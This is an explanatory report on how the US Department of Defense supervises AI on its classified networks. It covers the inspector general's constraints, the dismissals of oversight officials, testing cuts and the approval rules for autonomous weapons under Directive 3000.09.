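# Can the Executive Branch Supervise Its Own Use of AI in Classified Military Systems?

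## What AI runs on classified military systems, and what would effective supervision be?

The United States Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War, runs artificial intelligence (AI) on computer networks that hold secret and top-secret information. The software ranges from programs that find objects in drone video to the commercial language models behind ChatGPT and Grok. Officials in the executive branch, which the president heads, choose where to use it and do most of the checking. Members of Congress, judges, journalists and often the suppliers see far less of it because the work is secret. The department says existing law and its own supervision are enough. Critics say secrecy, too few staff and weak independence mean the department is in effect checking itself.

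### Classification and classified networks

US officials sort secrets into three main levels, which the German broadcaster DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. The level depends on how much harm a leak could do to national security. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a given level, but they must also need the specific material for their job, a requirement officials call "need-to-know". An analyst with a top-secret clearance who studies one country's missiles has no right to read about submarine patrols elsewhere. Need-to-know matters for supervision because an auditor or lawyer with the right clearance may still have to argue for access.

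The department does its most sensitive work in special access programmes, which admit only people on a list of names. The existence of some of these programmes is itself secret.

The department keeps secret and top-secret material on classified networks, separate from the public internet. A language model on these networks is a copy installed inside them, so the supplier does not automatically see what users ask it. The department grades its cloud computing networks by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026).

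The law classifies government information systems as "national security systems" if they carry classified material or support intelligence work, military command, or weapons. Many of the rules that govern AI in civilian agencies do not apply to these systems.

According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), the department started a pilot programme in October 2026 that uses AI to manage its classification processes. In the memo behind the pilot, the department blamed "dysfunction" on outdated procedures. If the pilot grows, AI will help manage the secrecy rules that determine who may inspect other software.

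### The main kinds of military AI

The department defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally need human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, making predictions or taking action. That definition covers very different kinds of software, and what a supervisor has to check depends on the kind.

Image recognition is the longest established of the large efforts. The department began the Maven project in 2017. Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. A supervisor can test such a program with a fairly settled method, which is to run it on images that people have already labelled and count the misses and false alarms. The result holds only for terrain, weather and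 sensors like those in the test.

Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir Technologies. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as the department's flagship platform for command and control, battlefield awareness and combining intelligence. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends, ranks or summarises, for instance possible targets, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Supervisors need to check more than the software's error rates, because an officer with a long ranked list and little time may approve nearly everything on it, and a test of the software alone would not reveal that.

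Language models produce text in answer to written requests, and people use them to draft, summarise, translate and write code. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Staff can use ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok for unclassified work through GenAI.mil, the department's own portal. On the classified side, users of Maven work with ChatGPT and Grok. Nobody can list in advance everything users will ask of such a model, so good results on the tasks tested are weak evidence of how it will perform on others.

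Software agents, most of which now run on language models, carry out several steps on their own, such as searching a database, comparing the results and passing them on. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer's office (CDAO), which sets AI policy for the department, has a project called Agent Network with the military command for the Indo-Pacific region. On its website, the CDAO describes a plan to deploy "initial targeting agents within the first year". A supervisor has to examine an agent's final answer, each action that led to it and the permissions that allowed each action.

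Autonomous weapons, once a person has activated them, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, a publicly known example, detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself when in automatic mode. It predates modern AI by decades, so a weapon can be autonomous without AI, although newer weapons increasingly combine the two. Department policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". No law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, as the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out to the secretary of defense in July 2026 (Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*).

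These categories overlap in practice. The Maven Smart System now contains image recognition, decision support and language models, and a supervisor who approved one component in 2024 would know little about the whole system in 2026.

### What a count of 378 can tell

The department counts its AI by "use case", a specific situation in which it uses AI. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had 378 use cases as of February 2026.

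The number shows that AI has spread well beyond a few pilot projects, and a supervisor could start from a list of that length. But the number is probably too low. The officials said that they had based the count on the data available, that they were seeking more, and that the real total was likely higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs, a far smaller organisation, reported 229 use cases for 2024, as the GAO director Carol Harris told a House subcommittee (Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*). The two agencies may define a "use case" differently, but it would be surprising if the armed forces had so few more.

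The count of use cases does not reflect how widely a tool is used or how serious its consequences are. A tool that drafts travel forms and a tool that recognises targets each count as one use case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the department's technology, said that 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). By July, GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). This growth could leave the number of use cases almost unchanged if all of GenAI.mil counts as one entry or a handful.

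The total also does not show how many of the 378 run on classified networks. The Department of War's (2026) January AI strategy refers to "special initiatives" in classified annexes, and it is unclear from the published figure whether they are included.

Outsiders have little to compare the 378 figure with. Most federal agencies must file an inventory of their AI use cases, but GAO noted in an earlier study of generative AI that the Department of Defense is exempt. FedScoop reported that the White House budget office's public tally for 2025 came to about 3,600 use cases and left out both the department and the intelligence agencies. That tally also includes pilots and retired systems as well as active ones, so comparing 378 with 3,600 would not show the military's share.

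### How language models reached the classified networks

Anthropic's model Claude was the first that the Pentagon brought into its classified networks, and the company signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the department in July 2025, according to *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, an Axios article from early 2026. Military users worked with Claude inside Palantir's Maven tools. The department's AI office also had deals with xAI, OpenAI and Google, according to an article on a George Washington University website, but at that point their models were used only in unclassified settings, according to Axios.

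The department therefore depended on a single language model for its classified work, which Michael later called a mistake whatever one thought of the supplier. Its relationship with Anthropic collapsed in February 2026 over limits the company wanted on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the same days, the press reported a deal to use Grok in classified systems (23 February) and OpenAI published an account of its own agreement (28 February). Warren cites both.

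The larger step came on 1 May 2026, when the Department of War's press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies would deploy their technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use". The department's stated purposes were broad: to streamline data synthesis, improve situational awareness and "augment warfighter decision-making".

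The eight agreements did not each put a new model into use. Some of the companies provide mainly computing infrastructure, and Reflection, a start-up, had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote her letter two months later. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some firms were already under contract while others were still settling details. The department did not announce when the models would become available or what, if anything, it would pay. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that the department's plans for the models were also unclear, although a CDAO official said the department wanted to extend GenAI.mil itself to the secret and higher levels.

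Michael said that by September about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. He expected the rest to move by the end of September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The ban may have had exceptions, since Breaking Defense noted reports in May that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

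### The question, and five tests for an answer

The department has a serious case that the executive branch can monitor the systems it deploys. Its own people hold the clearances, know the missions and have access to the systems, and the law binds them whatever a contract says. A senior official told Axios that negotiating individual uses with a supplier would be unworkable, and one can extend that argument to any outsider who wants a say in operations.

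Critics start by pointing out how little people outside the department can confirm. Warren asked the department for the full text of the eight agreements, its method of deciding which level of human judgment is "appropriate", and details of any AI that helps to select targets and how the department checks that AI's accuracy. She wrote that the department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details about these matters. Her letter is good evidence that a senator could not get answers through ordinary channels, but it is not evidence that the department lacks them, and much of the dispute depends on that difference. Insiders can see the systems, but they answer to the people who want to use them and so are less free to object than outsiders, who have less information.

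GAO's AI Accountability Framework, a set of 31 practices for agencies that use AI, provides a partial standard for supervision. Harris describes its four principles. Governance covers goals, staff and risk management. Data covers the quality and origin of the information that goes into a system. Performance covers whether the system and its parts do what their owners intended, and monitoring covers whether the system stays reliable and relevant over time. Because the framework mainly concerns how an agency manages AI, it is more useful for judging the condition of a system than the position of the person who inspects it. Effective supervision depends on both, and five tests cover them.

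A supervisor must know what AI is deployed, which draws on two of GAO's principles. Under the performance principle, an agency catalogues the components of each system, and under the data principle, it documents its data sources. Harris warned that an agency without an accurate inventory could base its oversight of AI on faulty data. She was speaking of Veterans Affairs, but an office that believes its own count of 378 is too low has the same problem.

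Knowing that a model is in use is of limited value to someone who can't judge it. GAO's framework places recruiting qualified staff under governance and assessing results against defined measures under performance. On a classified network the two are hard to separate, because public test scores reveal little about how a model will perform on a secret task, and someone with clearance and expertise has to design a new test. Such people are scarce. The department's office for responsible AI had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

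The supervisor must also be free to find fault. Even an honest, capable officer has a reason to phrase doubts gently if their next promotion depends on the commander who wants the system. So does an official whom the secretary can dismiss. GAO asks managers, under its governance principle, to foster a good attitude toward internal controls. That helps, but it does not protect people who report bad news.

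Effective supervision also requires the power to switch off or restrict a model when monitoring, in GAO's sense, reveals that it has become unreliable. The removal of Anthropic's models shows how hard that can be. The department's leaders wanted it and the president had set a six-month deadline, yet around six months later roughly a tenth of the classified work still had to move. A supervisor who wanted to halt a popular system against its users' wishes would have less power to do so, unless the rules gave that supervisor a veto and the engineers had a replacement ready.

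Finally, someone outside the department must receive the findings. For secret work, that cannot always be the public, but it can be a congressional committee with clearances, or GAO. Governance in the framework includes accountability, which requires at least that outsiders know whom to question. This has become harder to find out. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the department renamed the CDAO on 13 November 2026. The office's new website names only its head and his deputy. When Vincent asked later that month who was directing the Maven Smart System, the department's spokespersons would not confirm a name.

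## Who inside the executive branch supervises it, and how independent are they?

Everyone in the executive branch who checks the military's AI ultimately works for the president. Internal auditors can still do useful work, as they do in banks, but their usefulness depends largely on which files they may open, who hired them and who can fire them. The table lists the supervisors in order of their distance from the user, starting with the nearest.

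| Supervisor | What they may see | What they may stop | Who appoints them | Who can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders | All use within their command | Any use within their command | The armed forces; for the top posts, the president and Senate | Superiors, the Secretary, the president |
| Top military lawyers | Plans and weapons on which they advise | Nothing directly | The president and Senate | The president |
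| General Counsel | Legal questions across the department | Nothing directly | The president and Senate | The president |
| CDAO | Its own systems, and what other units report to it | Its own projects | The Secretary | The Secretary |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Test records across the department | Full production of a major weapon, until the director has reported | The president and Senate | The president, who must give Congress reasons |
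| Intelligence and privacy oversight officials | Files of intelligence units, handling of personal data | Nothing directly | The Secretary | The Secretary |
| Inspector general | Department records, unless the Secretary objects on security grounds | Nothing directly | The president and Senate | The president, with 30 days' notice and reasons to Congress |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes | Nothing | The president and Senate | The president |
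| White House | Everything | Everything | Voters | Voters, or Congress by impeachment |

Commanders, the Secretary and the president hold nearly all the power to stop a system, and they are also the people who want to use it. Most of the others who supervise it can only advise, inspect or report.

### Commanders and their lawyers

A commander can react faster than any other supervisor. If a targeting tool starts recommending empty buildings, the officer in charge can have an analyst compare its output with other intelligence and, that same afternoon, tell the staff to stop using it. But commanders also use the tool themselves and want the speed it offers. Their superiors judge them on the operation, and few of them have staff to spare for measuring how often a model is wrong.

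Military lawyers, known as judge advocates, advise commanders on whether a planned strike is lawful, and some review new weapons. A commander may reject their advice but then has to answer for the result. The most senior lawyer in each service is its judge advocate general. Federal law forbids anyone in the department to interfere with that officer's ability to give independent legal advice to the service's leaders.

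On 21 February 2025 Pete Hegseth, who had become Secretary of Defense a month earlier, announced that he was replacing the judge advocates general of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said in the following days that they were not well suited to the job, and that he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as roadblocks. A Secretary can reasonably want advisers he trusts, and the ban on interference does not guarantee any particular officer the post. The greater effect may be on more junior lawyers. Competent lawyers can disagree about whether an officer working through a ranked list of targets is exercising enough judgment, and a junior lawyer who has just seen the most senior ones replaced may choose the more convenient of two defensible answers. Whether that has happened would be very hard to measure.

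The General Counsel, a civilian political appointee, is the department's chief legal officer and makes the final decision within the department on what is lawful. This authority matters for AI because the May 2026 agreements with suppliers allow "lawful operational use". The department is also the General Counsel's client, so the same office advises the Secretary on the rules and represents the department when someone investigates the Secretary.

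### The AI office and its new superior

The CDAO has had two jobs from the start. In a February 2022 memo, the Defense Department put the office in charge of AI policy and also asked it to "break down barriers to data and AI adoption", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). These jobs will sometimes conflict, because overseeing AI policy can require the office to slow adoption.

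The CDAO's place in the hierarchy has changed repeatedly. Its predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, began in 2018 under the department's chief information officer. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks replaced the centre with the CDAO, which reported directly to her. She later said this was meant to produce an "empowered" CDAO. On 14 August 2025 her successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the office down a level to report to the under secretary for research and engineering, which the Congressional Research Service calls "an effective demotion".

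Feinberg wrote in his memo that the move would put AI strategy, development and implementation under one official and so "accelerate capability delivery". He said it would also bring research closer to operations, settle who looks after the department's large AI platforms in the long run, and streamline "management and oversight while preserving statutory responsibilities". Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the troops would conclude that AI was no longer a priority.

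Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, gave the opposite account in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the move had made AI "more prominent" and freed the office from running its own business administration, so it could concentrate on delivering tools. So far, the rapid growth of GenAI.mil supports his account on this point.

Shanahan worried about neglect, but too much enthusiasm can also weaken a supervisor. The head of the CDAO now reports to Emil Michael, who is charged with getting AI into use quickly and publicises the growth in users as a success. A CDAO chief who wanted to hold back a popular model could once go straight to the deputy secretary, but now has to go through Michael first. The old arrangement did not guarantee independence either, because deputy secretaries also want AI adopted. The thinly staffed Responsible AI Division ranks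 lower still, as part of the CDAO, and has to persuade the people who build and buy systems to follow its guidance.

Congress could move the office back up, as it did in a similar case with the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces. Senior officials had reportedly complained that the unit's place under research and engineering "impeded its influence", and in the defence act for fiscal year 2024 Congress ordered its director to report directly to the Secretary. Michael still included the unit when he consolidated the department's innovation organisations in 2025, so a reporting line written into law may protect an office less than it appears to.

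### The testing office

Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after years of complaints that the armed services judged their own weapons too leniently. In operational testing, ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions after its developers have finished their own trials. The director approves the test plans for major programmes, can see the test data, and reports to both the Secretary and Congress. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon worked.

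This is the closest thing to a veto that any internal supervisor has, although the department can still buy a weapon after a bad report. It suits ships and aircraft, which go through a long development programme with a clear decision at the end, but is much less suited to commercial language models, which arrive finished under agreements with their suppliers and change with each new version.

In late May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from more than 90 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found that some of the office's functions were redundant or not required by law. He also said that these functions slowed the delivery of weapons and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The services run most tests themselves, so some duplication is likely. But Congress set up a separate office to check their work because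 the services also want the weapons.

The department's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by a further two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would give the office the added job of making sure that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected in realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt. Neither change was final, since Congress decides the budget and both houses still had to agree on the committee's text. If both took effect as written, a much smaller office would take on one of the department's hardest testing problems.

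The department's wider cuts eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly 10% of its civilian workforce. GAO found that the department had no plan to review the effects, although the law forbids the Secretary to reduce the civilian workforce without an appropriate analysis, according to Military Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (2026). Hegseth had described the cuts as a way to make the government more efficient, and a Pentagon official said the department was evaluating GAO's findings. The total does not show how many of these positions involved testing, auditing or security review.

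### Intelligence and privacy officials

The department also has officials who check its intelligence units and its handling of personal data. They would be the natural people to ask whether analysts had used a language model to search information about Americans. They inspect units, collect reports of "questionable intelligence activities", and pass serious cases to the Secretary and to an intelligence oversight board at the White House.

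The officials who oversee compliance with intelligence and privacy rules cannot halt a programme, and the Secretary chooses them and can remove them. Their remit is also narrow. If a model misidentifies a building abroad, the error may break none of those rules and so fall outside their remit.

### The inspector general and the Secretary's power to halt an audit

The inspector general has more formal independence than anyone else inside the department. Under section 408 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees*, no member of the armed forces, active or reserve, may hold the post. The inspector general decides which audits and investigations are appropriate. The office also has its own general counsel, whose only client is the inspector general, so it does not depend on the Secretary's lawyers to interpret the law.

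The inspector general can compel outsiders to testify, after giving the Attorney General seven days' notice, and a federal court can enforce the order. This power would cover an engineer at an AI company but not federal employees, whose testimony the inspector general must get by other means.

For most departments, the law forbids the head to prevent an inspector general from starting, carrying out or completing an audit. The Department of Defense is an exception. Where an audit, investigation or subpoena needs access to certain kinds of information, the inspector general works "under the authority, direction, and control of the Secretary of Defense". The statute lists five kinds:

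- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence matters
- counterintelligence matters
- criminal investigations by other parts of the department that relate to national security
- other matters whose disclosure would be "a serious threat to national security".

The Secretary may then forbid the inspector general to begin, continue or finish the work, to see the information, or to issue a subpoena, if the Secretary considers this "necessary to preserve the national security interests of the United States". No one else has to agree. The inspector general must tell the armed services committees and several others in Congress within 30 days, and the Secretary has another 30 days to send them the reasons, so Congress might wait two months for an explanation. Section 408 gives Congress no vote on the decision.

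The Secretary's power covers most of what an outsider would want to know about AI on classified networks. For example, an audit of how well the Maven Smart System recognises targets would almost certainly fall within the five categories, because the auditors would need target lists, imagery and the plans built on them. The categories would probably not cover an audit of how many chatbot licences the department buys.

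Congress had a good reason for adding the rule in 1982. Every audit increases the number of people who know a secret plan, and a leak could get soldiers killed. Congress let the Secretary limit that risk on condition that Congress was told. GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) lists seven agencies with such a power, including the Treasury, the Department of Justice and the Central Intelligence Agency.

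GAO asked the inspector general's office at each of the seven agencies whether its agency head had ever used the power. The only reported use was in January 1998, when the Attorney General delayed a report on how the Department of Justice had handled allegations linking the CIA and the Nicaraguan Contras to crack cocaine. The Attorney General did so because the report contained information about an ongoing drug investigation. When that investigation ended six months later, the inspector general published the report unchanged.

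By May 2009, no Secretary of Defense had used the power in 27 years. That is some evidence of restraint, but it predates the department's use of modern AI. The power can also affect audits without being used, because an inspector general who expects a refusal may pick a different subject. Congress would receive no notice in that case.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Department of Defense. They learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason specific to each case. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Congress adopted that requirement in 2022 in response to dismissals Trump made in 2020.

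Storch and seven others sued. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them, Government Executive reported in *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). She reasoned that if they returned, the president could send the notice, wait 30 days and dismiss them again, so losing those 30 days was not the sort of irreparable harm that would justify reinstating them.

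Reyes then paused the case to wait for a Supreme Court ruling on the president's power to dismiss officials. On 29 June 2026 the court overruled a 1935 precedent and held, by six votes to three, that Congress could not limit the president to removing members of the Federal Trade Commission "for cause", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Inspectors general never had for-cause protection, so the requirement to give notice and reasons for removing them may survive. In July 2026 Reyes restarted the case and set dates for the next round of motions. The plaintiffs can realistically hope for back pay at most.

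The case means that a president can dismiss a serving inspector general without following the law and the dismissal will stand. The administration argues more broadly that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so officials who exercise it must answer to him. On that view, an inspector general whom nobody could remove would answer to no one, and voters could not correct the inspector general's mistakes. The argument is serious, and the Supreme Court has largely accepted it. But it concerns who should be in charge, and it gives no reason to expect candid reports on systems that the president and the Secretary favour.

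Steven Stebbins led the office as acting inspector general until the Senate confirmed Platte Moring on 18 December 2025, according to The Citadel's *Citadel professor to serve as next inspector general*. Moring worked in the Secretary's office as a deputy general counsel between 2019 and 2021, according to his biography from the inspector general's office (DoD OIG). That experience could help him find the department's records during an investigation, but he also used to work for the lawyers who now respond to his inquiries.

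Moring's largest assignment so far is overseeing the war with Iran, which the department calls Operation Epic Fury. Federal law requires a lead inspector general for any overseas contingency operation lasting more than 60 days. The inspectors general's council chose Moring for the role after Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, had asked it to name someone, according to Government Executive's *Inspector general group announces pick to lead oversight of Iran war* (2026). If he looks into how AI was used in the war, he will need plans and intelligence that the Secretary can withhold.

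Good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties warned that the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowers and watchdog offices, according to *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025). *Hegseth orders Pentagon overhaul of inspector-general complaint rules* (2026), from the small Ohio outlet J News Network, reported that on 6 October 2026 Hegseth announced a credibility standard for complaints to the inspector general and sharp limits on anonymous ones. He said commanders needed relief from so many frivolous complaints. The inspectors general's council is also under pressure, and its former leaders have drawn up recommendations to reform it, according to *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026).

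### What the inspector general could establish about the Secretary

The Signal affair shows how the inspector general's office handles a review of the head of its own department. On 15 March 2025 Hegseth used his personal phone to send details of an imminent attack on Houthi forces in Yemen to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The chat's 19 members included the editor of The Atlantic, whom the national security adviser had invited. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a review on 26 March. The office published *Evaluation of the Secretary of Defense's Reported Use of a Commercially Available Messaging Application* (2025) on 2 December, just over eight months later.

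The office compared Hegseth's message with an email, marked secret, that the commander of US forces in the Middle East had sent the evening before. It found that some operational details matched, including the number of crewed aircraft and their strike times. The office concluded that Hegseth had broken the department's rules against using a personal device for official business and sending non-public information over an unapproved app. It also found that he and his staff had failed to preserve the messages as federal records law requires. In its judgment, his use of Signal had put sensitive information at risk in a way that could have harmed US personnel and their mission. Stebbins signed these findings while serving in the post on an acting basis, without the standing that Senate confirmation gives.

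The department cooperated poorly with the investigators. Hegseth declined to be interviewed and sent a written statement in July. A senior official in his office refused to hand over the phone. The department supplied some of the messages, but the chat's settings had automatically deleted others. The White House Counsel's Office had sent the department a fuller record in connection with a lawsuit. The department declined to share that record, saying it had not created it. A deputy general counsel offered "additional context" for the findings without supporting documents, so the investigators printed it only in the comments at the end of the report.

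None of these refusals required the Secretary to use his power to halt an audit. The 30-day notice to Congress under section 408 does not apply when an official just turns down a request. The investigators also could not compel Hegseth to testify, because their subpoenas do not cover federal employees.

The investigators ultimately relied on the transcript in The Atlantic. An inquiry into a targeting model on a classified network would have no such transcript, because no journalist would be in the conversation. The system's own logs need not be set to delete automatically, so they might be better evidence if the department keeps them and hands them over.

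The office could not rule against Hegseth on the most serious question, whether he had disclosed classified information. He said he had decided, "in my sole discretion", that the details were unclassified or that he could safely declassify them. The investigators accepted that he had this authority and that only the president could overrule him. The same authority applies to information about AI. A Secretary can declassify a flattering test result and leave an embarrassing one secret, and an inspector general could not reverse either decision.

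The evaluation contained no recommendation about Hegseth himself. The office explained that his conduct was one instance of a department-wide problem and referred to a companion report that recommended better training for senior officials. The evaluation's only recommendation concerned how the military command for the Middle East marks paragraphs in classified emails. The senators had also asked how the department's policies compared with those of the White House and the intelligence agencies. The office did not answer because it has no jurisdiction outside the department. The same limit would apply to an AI system the department shared with the CIA.

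### The oversight board and the White House

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the only supervisor in the table, apart from the White House, that sits outside the department. Congress set it up to examine whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. No party may hold more than three of its five seats, and its members have access to classified material. The board can publish findings and give advice, but it cannot stop anything. It could reasonably examine AI that searches intercepted messages for terrorists, though its remit would cover little of the AI used in a conventional war.

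In late January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. That left one member, two short of the quorum the board needs to open new inquiries or adopt reports. The administration's lawyers argued that the law gave the members no protection from removal. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his order within weeks. The Supreme Court's decision of June 2026 makes a lasting victory for those two members very unlikely. The board can regain a quorum only if the president nominates new members and the Senate confirms them.

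The White House can see and stop any military use of AI, and it writes much of the policy. Liang reports that on 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that tasks the department with rewriting Directive 3000.09. The president's budget director, Russ Vought, has tried to reduce the influence of Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), on the departments. In March 2026 he wrote to department heads that GAO's views were "not binding". He was right legally, since GAO has only ever made recommendations, but a department that wants to ignore an unwelcome audit can now cite his memo.

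A president worried about a particular system could order it shut off faster than any inspector general could finish a report. The clearest use of that power over military AI so far is the February 2026 order to remove Anthropic's models, which followed the dispute over the company's limits on their use.

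## Which rules must a weapon or targeting system pass?

The strictest rules for military AI apply to weapons. A munition that picks its own targets must pass review by lawyers, testers and several of the department's most senior officials before troops can use it. A program that recommends targets to an officer faces far fewer required checks, because the department does not class it as a weapon.

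### The version of Directive 3000.09 in force

Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, dates from November 2012. As of March 2026, its latest update was from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That update lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials apply the policy. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the update imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

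On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether he met the 3 September deadline, and the department does not appear to have announced a new version. Since 2023 the law has required the Secretary to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, so their members may know more than the public. The directive's 2023 text is the safest guide to the rules, though a replacement may already be in force.

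A week after Trump's order, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would close its bases to US forces. Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, was less worried. He said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

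### Which weapons need senior approval

The rules depend mainly on who selects the target. Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator can monitor and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that homes in on the aircraft a pilot chose is semi-autonomous.

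A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank in general. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives an example where this distinction is hard to apply. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, the directive leaves unclear whether a person selected those targets.

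The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pointed out that the phrase had never appeared in department policy, and the 2023 directive does not contain it. In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but this describes the policy poorly, because the directive includes an approval process for weapons that attack without an operator in the loop.

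The rule requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, as Liang notes. In 2016 US diplomats at the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. A commander who sets the area, the time limit and the type of target might satisfy the standard without seeing any individual target. This flexibility is reasonable for a rule that covers everything from missile defence to small drones, but it makes a violation hard to prove.

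Four groups of weapons need no senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons that nobody intends to use in an autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or mass attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions about supervision and targets
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

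The Navy's Phalanx gun falls into the second group when it shoots down missiles aimed at its own ship. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's standards for design, testing and training, and other department rules determine who approves them.

The first exemption depends on how the military intends to use a system, so the same hardware may or may not qualify. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the defence company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on each attack. An armed service that buys the drone for use on those terms could avoid senior review. A commander who later wanted to remove the operator's final decision would need approval first, and an inspector would have to look at how the unit uses the drone to know whether an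 operator still makes that decision.

### Two approvals and a waiver

All other autonomous weapons need approval twice. The first approval comes before formal development, roughly when designers have a preliminary design and the department commits to building it. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must both agree, as must the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for input. The reviewers also need to see a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

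The second approval comes before fielding, which means any operational use, even of a prototype. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief as a reviewer. The reviewers could accept plans in the first round, but now they must verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, that operators can understand its controls and switch it off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. They also need a completed legal review and a system for detecting when new surroundings or data might cause failures. A working group of lawyers, testers, CDAO staff and military planners supports both rounds.

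The senior review is stronger than most of the department's internal checks because any one of the three officials can block a weapon by withholding approval. But all three work under the Secretary. One of them, Emil Michael, holds the research post, and his job is to speed up the use of AI. He also votes on whether an autonomous weapon may enter development.

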